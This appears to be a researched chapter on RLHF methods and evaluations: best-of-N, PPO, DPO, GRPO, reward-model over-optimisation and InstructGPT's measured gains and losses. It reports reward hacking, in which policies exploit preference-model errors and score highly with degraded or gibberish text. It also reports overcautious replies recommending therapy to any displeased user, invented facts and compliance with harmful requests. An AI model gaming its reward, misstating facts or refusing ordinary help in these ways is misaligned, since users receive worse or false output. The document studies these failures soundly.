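Developers can also use a preference model without reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and shows the user only the one the preference model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. The assistant's parameters don't change, and developers don't need to estimate advantages or tune a learning rate.

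Choosing the best response still changes the probabilities of what the user sees, so best-of-N has a KL divergence from the original model. If no two responses have the same score, it is

log N − (N − 1)/N

If a response scores higher than a share u of all possible responses, best-of-N returns it when it is drawn and the other N − 1 draws all score lower. This makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely as in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns gives the formula above. The result is 0.6 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 nats, so reaching the 14 nats of the earlier example would take more than 3 million responses to every prompt.

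Best-of-N can still be as effective as PPO. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average score, labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. Some of PPO's movement therefore improved neither the preference model's scores nor the labelers' judgments. A divergence of 10 nats also represents a different strength of optimisation in PPO than in best-of-N.

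In WebGPT, best-of-N did better than reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues tried best-of-N with 4, 16 and 64 answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO policy's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and applying best-of-N to the PPO policy brought little benefit over best-of-N alone. The researchers suggested several reasons. Web searches are unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. The preference model had been trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the PPO policy's answers. PPO also needs careful tuning, and a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

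The disadvantage of best-of-n sampling is that a service using best-of-64 would have to generate and score 64 responses for every one it delivered, and in WebGPT each of them required its own browsing session. PPO training takes a lot of compute, but it is done once, and afterwards the policy uses the same compute per answer as any other model of its size. Best-of-n therefore suits a research system with few questions better than an assistant with many customers.

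### Errors that are hard to see

PPO can succeed at maximising the wrong quantity, as it did in the 2019 run with the reversed signs. Reversing the whole reward R(x, y) turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that this would usually produce incoherent text, an obvious failure. But the same bug also flipped the penalty's own sign, so the penalty kept its usual effect. The policy therefore maximised −r(x, y) minus the usual penalty, and it wrote fluent sentences with the lowest scores it could find, even when the opening of the story was innocuous. Neither the fluency of the text nor the size of the divergence would have revealed the fault.

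Most errors are less dramatic and merely make the results worse. Huang and colleagues listed 25 details that mattered when they rebuilt the summarisation system from OpenAI's paper and code. Several concern the token that marks the end of a text:

- Many programs use the end token to fill up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Training then ignores it, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate filler token.
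- A preference model's score is valid only at the end token, so a summary without one has no proper score. They gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also discourages the policy from writing too much.
- They had the policy generate exactly 53 tokens each time and then cut the summary at the first end token.

Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, so the ratio in PPO's objective would differ from 1 before any update and the KL penalty would be unreliable. They also tested an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch. Summaries became shorter and were chosen less often by the GPT-3.5 judge, but the step made no difference among summaries of similar length.

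With these details in place, the method worked. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each, with one learning rate for all three stages. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, but they also won at every length. This is good evidence that the 2020 result did not depend on anything specific to OpenAI's systems. It is weaker evidence about people's preferences, because no person judged the summaries and the smallest preference model matched GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time.

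The reproduction also indicates that PPO has to change little about the pretrained model. Huang and colleagues marked each token in their trained models' summaries by how highly the pretrained model would have ranked it. Most tokens were the pretrained model's first choice. The differences were mostly at the beginning of the summary and at the end, where the trained models stop and the pretrained one carries on. They concluded that the ability to summarize arguably comes mostly from pretraining.

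### What has joined PPO since 2021

PPO's complexity encouraged researchers to look for ways to do without parts of it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, removes the preference model, the value function and the sampling of new responses. It starts from the formula for the best policy, which can be rearranged to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

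The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the scores of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Developers can therefore put β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] in place of the score in the ordinary preference loss, log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), and train the policy directly on the labelers' choices. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

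DPO is much easier to run, and by early 2024 developers had used it for openly available models such as Zephyr and Mixtral. But in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of responses, without generating new ones during training. Huang and colleagues also compared the scores implied by DPO policies with those of ordinary preference models trained on the same data in the same order. At all three model sizes, the DPO scores predicted labelers' choices less accurately.

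Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the sampling but drops the value function. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't estimate which tokens helped, but it also has no value network to store and train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2025 textbook, presents GRPO beside PPO, which uses the same clipped ratio.

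PPO is still used as a baseline. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with it on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The settings came from a popular open-source library, whose defaults include a β of 0.05, a λ of 0.95 and four passes over each batch, all unchanged from 2020.

A larger change is to replace the preference model with a simple check, which is possible for a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that comes with tests. Such a check doesn't reward an answer for being long, but it can miss faults it doesn't test for. DeepSeek used GRPO with rewards of this kind to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. No such check exists for qualities like the tact of a letter, and DeepSeek still used preference models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

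## When the score rises and quality falls

PPO and best-of-N both favour responses that the preference model scores highly. Some of these responses are good, and others score highly only because of the preference model's errors. Over-optimisation begins when the errors outweigh the improvements, and the score keeps rising while people like the responses less. Researchers often call this an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

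Stiennon and colleagues expected the problem because a preference model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a model that can give only three answers to a prompt. Two of them appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a faulty reward scores it highest. Only about 4% of randomly sampled pairs would include the rare answer, and the reward ranks the two common ones correctly, so it would pass most tests. Strong optimisation would still make the model settle on the rare answer, reducing average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

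Quality can improve before it falls, because a rare answer has to become many times more probable before it affects the average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a five-output example in which the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger.

### From better summaries to gibberish

To find out how far they could optimise, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against a single preference model, an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, varying β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Among the policies they list for this model, a β of 0.10 led to a divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 to 9.4 nats and 0.05 to 19 nats. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own, and the researchers compared the results with the preference model's predictions.

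Light optimisation against the preference model made the summaries better. With more optimisation, labelers' preference for them fell further below the model's prediction. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from a policy that had diverged from the supervised model by 250 nats. For a 50-token summary, that makes each token on average about 150 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. One of the posts came from a Reddit user who had waited a month for a landlord to repair a fridge. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "pls halp". All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass"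 and a plea with "pls". The researchers noted that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

Some of these habits match errors in the final 1.3-billion-parameter preference model, which favoured long summaries and usually gave a summary a higher score if it ended with a pointless request for advice. The earlier version probably had similar faults. The optimised summaries in its training data also came from systems that had diverged much less, by at most 3.2 nats, so labelers never had the chance to reject anything like the fridge summary.

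### ROUGE failed sooner

A hand-written metric can be over-optimised too. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either the word-overlap measure ROUGE or one of three preference models. Labelers then judged the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the preference models. Even picking the best of 2,048 samples produces a divergence of only 6.6 nats from the supervised model.

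ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of summary pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance. The largest preference model also agreed with labelers less often on those pairs, but still did better than chance.

These results support the method despite its faults. Without a preference model, developers would have had to optimise something like ROUGE, which gave less improvement before quality fell. They can also retrain a preference model on new comparisons, which they can't do with ROUGE. The test somewhat favoured the preference models, because the same group of labelers supplied the models' training data and judged the results.

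### Early remedies

The KL penalty was the standard safeguard. It discourages good and bad departures from the reference model alike, so a penalty strong enough to prevent gibberish also limits real improvements. The best penalty weight, β, also varies between models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which tests a newer safeguard, used values from 0.005 to 0.1 for four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

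Developers could also stop training before quality fell, but they couldn't use the score to decide when, because it would still be rising. Bai and colleagues described a rigorous check, in which crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. When they tried this, the policies improved, but by less than the preference model predicted. The check is slow and expensive because every run requires new human judgements.

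Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly. When labelers judge the current policy's responses, the next preference model can learn which of its predecessor's high scores were wrong. Stiennon and colleagues did this after their over-optimisation experiment. Of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train their final preference models, about 8,700 were between two summaries from a single policy trained against the earlier version.

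In a controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only responses from their early models. The second drew a third of its comparisons from the early models, a third from best-of-N sampling and a third from recent RLHF policies. They then trained a policy against each preference model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the advantage came from the kind of comparisons, not their number.

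This remedy has to be repeated because each new policy can exploit new errors in the preference model. The comparisons also become harder. The final preference model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the early models' responses, 70% for best-of-N and 67% for the RLHF policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the range of new data. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by showing workers several snapshots at once.

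Larger preference models make fewer errors for a policy to exploit. When Bai and colleagues trained small policies against preference models of the same size, the policies eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter preference model. But a larger preference model takes more compute to run during PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues had found that their largest one trained less stably.

### A second opinion from the other half of the data

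Developers can look for over-optimisation without collecting more judgements. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only to check the results.

The two scores agreed closely at first, for about 150,000 training samples with 52-billion-parameter preference models. After that, the preference model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did, so part of the apparent progress came from peculiarities of one half of the data. The scores diverged in every run, but larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

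Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive, because both preference models can make the same mistakes. If the workers who labelled both halves favour long answers, both preference models will learn to favour them, and the scores will agree while the policy pads its responses. The test can reveal over-optimisation but can't rule it out. The researchers also limited responses in these runs to 32 tokens, much shorter than a typical assistant's answer.

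For much of training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The proposed explanation is that when a policy has changed only slightly, doubling the change doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence.

An over-optimised assistant can still write coherently. At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The team partly solved this by increasing the share of training prompts that simply asked for help.

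### Curves for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in much more detail by replacing the labelers with the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the InstructGPT model to score the results. Because these scores cost almost nothing, the researchers could track quality throughout optimisation.

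They expressed the judge's average score R in terms of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes how quickly errors reduce them. R is zero at the start by definition. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to that point, where its slope is infinite.

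With α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning formula, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, a divergence of 4 nats gives d = 2 and R = 1.45. R peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats, then falls to 0.8 at 100 nats and −1.6 at 250 nats, well below the starting model.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it predicted the results well when they later sampled up to 60,000. Larger preference models had smaller values of β in both formulas, so quality fell more slowly. More data also helped, but preference models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same 2,000 four times brought no benefit.

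The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy stopped moving at a smaller divergence, but the judge's score at any given divergence did not improve. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

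Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the preference model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Random noise in the preference model's scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. On average, quality then rises half as much as the score, but it never falls.

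### What a synthetic judge can miss

One of the researchers' examples shows how the judge can be wrong. They asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter preference model to choose among its answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which the preference model scored at 0.23 and the judge at 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which the preference model scored at 0.90 and the judge at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the judge scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

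Most people would prefer the sponge, but the curves count errors like this one as quality. They therefore show how far the small preference models depart from a larger one, not from people. All the models also belonged to the GPT-3 family and may have shared faults, which Gao and colleagues gave as a reason the results might not transfer to real use. They also acknowledged that their experiment leaves out cases where labelers' choices differ from what people want. All of these problems could hide some over-optimisation.

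The rise and fall in quality is well supported, because Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human labelers. But the values of α and β, and the divergence at which quality peaks, could be quite different when people are the judges, so a developer can't use the published curves to decide when to stop training.

### Later measurements and remedies

Methods without a separate preference model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found a good fit. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of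 Large Models*, also describes over-optimisation across RLHF, DPO and selection methods such as best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much fresh comparisons would help. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new preference model for each, the final score rises by βd log k. With the values from the earlier example, a policy that moves a distance of 10 in one round scores 0.8, while one that moves the same distance in four rounds of 2.5 would score 6.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to stop holding when the rounds become too short.

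*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations, again with a model as the judge. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the preference models came to match the judge more closely, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimisation. These results support collecting fresh comparisons, but not the prediction that more rounds will keep adding large gains.

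*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. The paper proposes correcting the reward to account for its possible errors. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models succeeds without a KL penalty.

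The number of comparisons limits how much optimisation a preference model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out this limit by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the expected best of N grows roughly as the square root of log N. A divergence of K nats allows a choice among about e^K responses, which gives the square root of K that Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had seen. But M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

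√min(log M, K)

Once the divergence K is much larger than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation has no information left to use and risks exploiting errors. In this model, developers should let the permitted divergence grow only with log M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter judge and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality they could reach closely followed the square root of log M. By this rule, going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would add only about three quarters as much quality as going from 600 to 300,000, though both are 500-fold increases. For the smallest preference models, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, but growth is very slow under either rule. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses, and left tests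 with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict, before any optimisation, how much human-rated quality will change as a given score rises. Its predictions cover only small divergences, far below the 250 nats that produced the fridge summary.

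## What the trained assistants gained and lost

When developers stopped optimising in time, people clearly preferred the trained models to the original ones. Published evaluations measured this preference and also tested for false statements, toxic text, bias and lost abilities. The trained models did much better on some of these tests than on others.

### Better summaries, on Reddit and beyond

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare their models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. People preferred the supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, although it had been trained to imitate summaries like the users'. They preferred those of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy, which was a tenth of the supervised model's size, 61% of the time.

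The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better, although length explained about a third of its advantage. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

The policies had trained only on Reddit posts, but their summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were nearly as good as the human-written references. They had therefore learned more than how to summarise posts about relationships. However, the references were a modest standard, since the project's labelers rated them below the first three sentences of the article.

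### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on about 3,200 prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. The average customer supplied fewer than two prompts, so no single use dominated. Labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which was the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range.

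Supervised fine-tuning produced better responses than GPT-3 did even with a good prompt, and reinforcement learning improved them further. Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points) over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time (±4 points) over GPT-3 with a good prompt.

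In the log odds that preference models use, 85% is a lead of 1.7 and 71% is a lead of 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half of the gap without any training.

The test favoured InstructGPT because customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so most were plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. A customer who wanted names for a baby boy, for example, would type a numbered list that began with Alfred and Theo and let the model continue it. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

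Labelers also answered specific questions about each response. They found that InstructGPT's responses were more suitable for a customer assistant and more often attempted the right task and obeyed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer. Most of the other faults they looked for, such as violent content or harmful advice, were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models.

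### What a win rate can show

A win rate is relative, so a response can win and still be poor. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user supplied a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time instead of writing the list. InstructGPT also gave a baking time, but then listed the ingredients with quantities that appear nowhere in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef. Almost anyone would choose InstructGPT's response, but a shopper who used it would be relying on invented amounts.

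A win rate also depends on who is judging. OpenAI had selected and instructed these labelers, who could not see how the customer would use a response. They were not necessarily experts on the topic, so they could prefer a fluent response that was false. The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT, but they judged the same mix of prompts.

InstructGPT was trained with helpfulness as the first priority, but it won a final evaluation that put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The 85% is good evidence that people following OpenAI's instructions preferred InstructGPT's responses for this mix of requests. It can't show how much better the responses were, whether their facts were right, or whether the customers would have agreed.

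### Invented content and false answers

Ouyang and colleagues measured whether a model's statements were true because they could not measure honesty directly, which would require comparing the statements with what the model believes.

Some prompts include all the information a response should contain, such as an article to summarise. Inventions are easiest to catch on these tasks, because a labeler can check the response against the source. GPT-3 added information that was not in the source 41% of the time, and InstructGPT still did so 21% of the time.

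For questions without a source, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts fully only if it is both true and informative, because a model could avoid every falsehood by always declining to comment.

The size of the improvement on this test is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they called the improvement in human ratings "small but significant". Automatic scores, which came from models trained to grade the answers, rose much more, from 25% to 69% for the largest models. The researchers acknowledged that these scores overstated the gains. The human ratings are more trustworthy, and they support a real but modest improvement. The smallest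 InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The researchers also tried telling the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest policy trained with plain PPO then gave true answers 94% of the time instead of 76%, according to the automatic scores, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 59%. The policy was withholding some answers it could have given correctly.

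### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, such as one about a team suspended for hazing. They chose openings spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. An automatic detector scored the completions, and labelers also rated completions of 1,729 of the openings.

When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. The largest models then had almost the same average toxicity score, 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3, and labelers also rated them about equally toxic.

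A model can score low on toxicity and still write poor completions. The supervised model was the least toxic, but labelers liked its completions least and found that they continued the openings poorly. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many of them were very short or degenerate.

The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. In one pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. The researchers calculated how probable the model found each sentence relative to the other and measured the balance by its entropy:

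H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the first sentence's share of the probability. H is 1 bit when the model gives both sentences equal probability and 0 when it gives all the probability to one. A split of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74 bits.

Training did not reduce bias by this measure, on which lower scores indicate more bias. The largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits on Winogender, a test of gender and occupation, and the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers more kinds of stereotype, GPT-3 averaged 0.410 and InstructGPT averaged 0.413. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT scored as more biased, averaging 0.696 on Winogender and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs.

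The measure is crude because it gives the same score to a model that strongly expects female mechanics and one that strongly expects male ones. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the bias, and thought models following an instruction had simply become more certain of their choices, whether or not these matched a stereotype. InstructGPT did not clearly improve on these tests, but the results are weak evidence that the respectful prompt made it more prejudiced.

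### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried about it because a large loss would give developers a reason to use capable models that lack this training. They found such losses when they tested their first PPO policies on public benchmarks.

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. In each cell, the first score is for prompts without worked examples and the second is for prompts with them. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, and those in DROP often require counting or arithmetic. Both are scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. PPO-ptx is the variant that also trains on ordinary pretraining text.

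| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

Plain PPO lost about 21 points on SQuADv2 without examples in the prompt, and PPO-ptx recovered 16 of them. PPO-ptx also recovered about two thirds of the loss in translation, and on HellaSwag it recovered more than had been lost. On DROP without examples, it recovered only two of the 14 points lost. On RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, even plain PPO beat GPT-3.

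Supervised training also contributed to the alignment tax. The supervised model, trained only on demonstrations, scored just 15.8 on DROP without worked examples. Part of this loss may come from a change of style, since a full-sentence answer matches an expected answer like "25 to 44" less closely. The other DROP results fit this explanation: when worked examples showed the models the short form, the supervised model matched GPT-3 and PPO-ptx came within two points of it.

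Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained, and the preference model's scores fell sharply. Giving enough weight to the pretraining text restored performance on both benchmarks and lowered the scores much less.

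Training on pretraining text has limits too. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long as usual, it began above GPT-3 on both benchmarks but ended slightly below it. They also warned that some of the added text contains unwanted behaviour and could bring it back in the model, and they suggested filtering out toxic content.

Anthropic's results were more favourable for large models. Askell and colleagues' prompt made small models worse at coding but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter ones. Bai and colleagues then reported that RLHF reduced their smaller models' performance but improved their larger models on almost all of the language tests. They also found that RLHF was compatible with training for specialised skills such as Python coding and summarisation.

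OpenAI's losses appeared in a model more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two groups used different starting models, training prompts and benchmarks, and nobody tested one group's procedure on the other's benchmarks. The tax therefore depended on the details of training, and developers had to measure it for each new model.

### Mistakes that remained

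Ouyang and colleagues described several faults they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT model. They picked prompts that illustrate these faults well, so the examples don't show how often each one occurs.

- InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported them, but never questioned whether anyone should eat socks.
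- It hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Only at the end did it mention that the pumpkin might break.
- It did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or asked for a summary with an exact number of sentences.
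- It often replied in English to requests in other languages. A request in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog produced an English story that kept the Swedish word for frog, "groda".

The last fault is also a sign of progress, because GPT-3 did not write a story at all. Almost all of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about code. The researchers saw this as promising, since nobody can supervise a model on every task, but they did not measure how reliably InstructGPT did it.

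The hedging may have come partly from the instruction to reward humility. The researchers suspected that the model accepted false premises because few training prompts contained any. They believed that adversarial data collection, in which people search for requests that make the model fail and add them to the training data, could greatly reduce both faults. The model still produced toxic, sexual and violent text without being asked.

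### Harmful requests

Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed the user's instructions even when this could cause harm. Given a published prompt about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed similar questions, such as how to get away with murder, instead of answering. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice on shoplifting.

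The toxicity test showed the same problem. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive text, the largest GPT-3 had an average toxicity score of 0.285, and the largest InstructGPT had 0.400. At 6 billion parameters, the scores were 0.261 for GPT-3 and 0.512 for InstructGPT. At 1.3 billion, the two models barely differed. Training had made the models better at following instructions, and the larger ones followed requests for abusive text as readily as requests for polite text.

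This followed from putting helpfulness first in the training data, which the researchers did because the alternative required design decisions they were not ready to make. Whether a text is harmful depends on its use, and someone might want toxic sentences to train a toxicity detector. A model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. The researchers planned to explore refusals later, and thought developers should be able to adjust what a model refuses for each application.

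The researchers had even more trouble defining harm for the evaluation. At first they asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. In the final instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, but labelers could prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

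Bai and colleagues trained for both aims and measured how strongly they conflict. A preference model trained only on their helpfulness comparisons, or only on their harm comparisons, did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other set. Guessing would have given results near 50%, so the model was systematically wrong. When a user asks for help with a crime, for example, a model trained only on helpfulness gives the fullest answer the highest score, but the workers marked that answer as more harmful. Likewise, a model trained only to avoid harm tends to score evasive answers to ordinary questions too highly.

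Preference models trained on both datasets could learn to favour help for ordinary requests and polite refusals for harmful ones. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the assistant trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness. But helpfulness and harmlessness were hard to balance. Some earlier policies, for example, recommended therapy to any displeased user.

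OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised this document around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Faithfulness is limited, however, because OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within these, and users direct the model within both. A user's request therefore cannot override a safety boundary, whereas helpfulness to the user came first in InstructGPT's training data.

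The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version. Where no boundary applies, the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email, but leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give a model little help with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

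## What the data, labour and computing cost

Developers who use RLHF have to pay labelers, supervise them and run several large models at once. The projects published their dataset sizes but much less information about hours, wages and computing. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from a project's main account of its data and training.

| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Labelers | Largest policy (parameters) | Reported compute |
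|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | none needed | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | — | 774 million | — |
| Stiennon and colleagues | about 123,000 summaries by Reddit users, unpaid | 64,832 | at least 36 | 6.7 billion | 320 GPU-days |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | about 100,000, including comparisons | counted with demonstrations | — | 175 billion | — |
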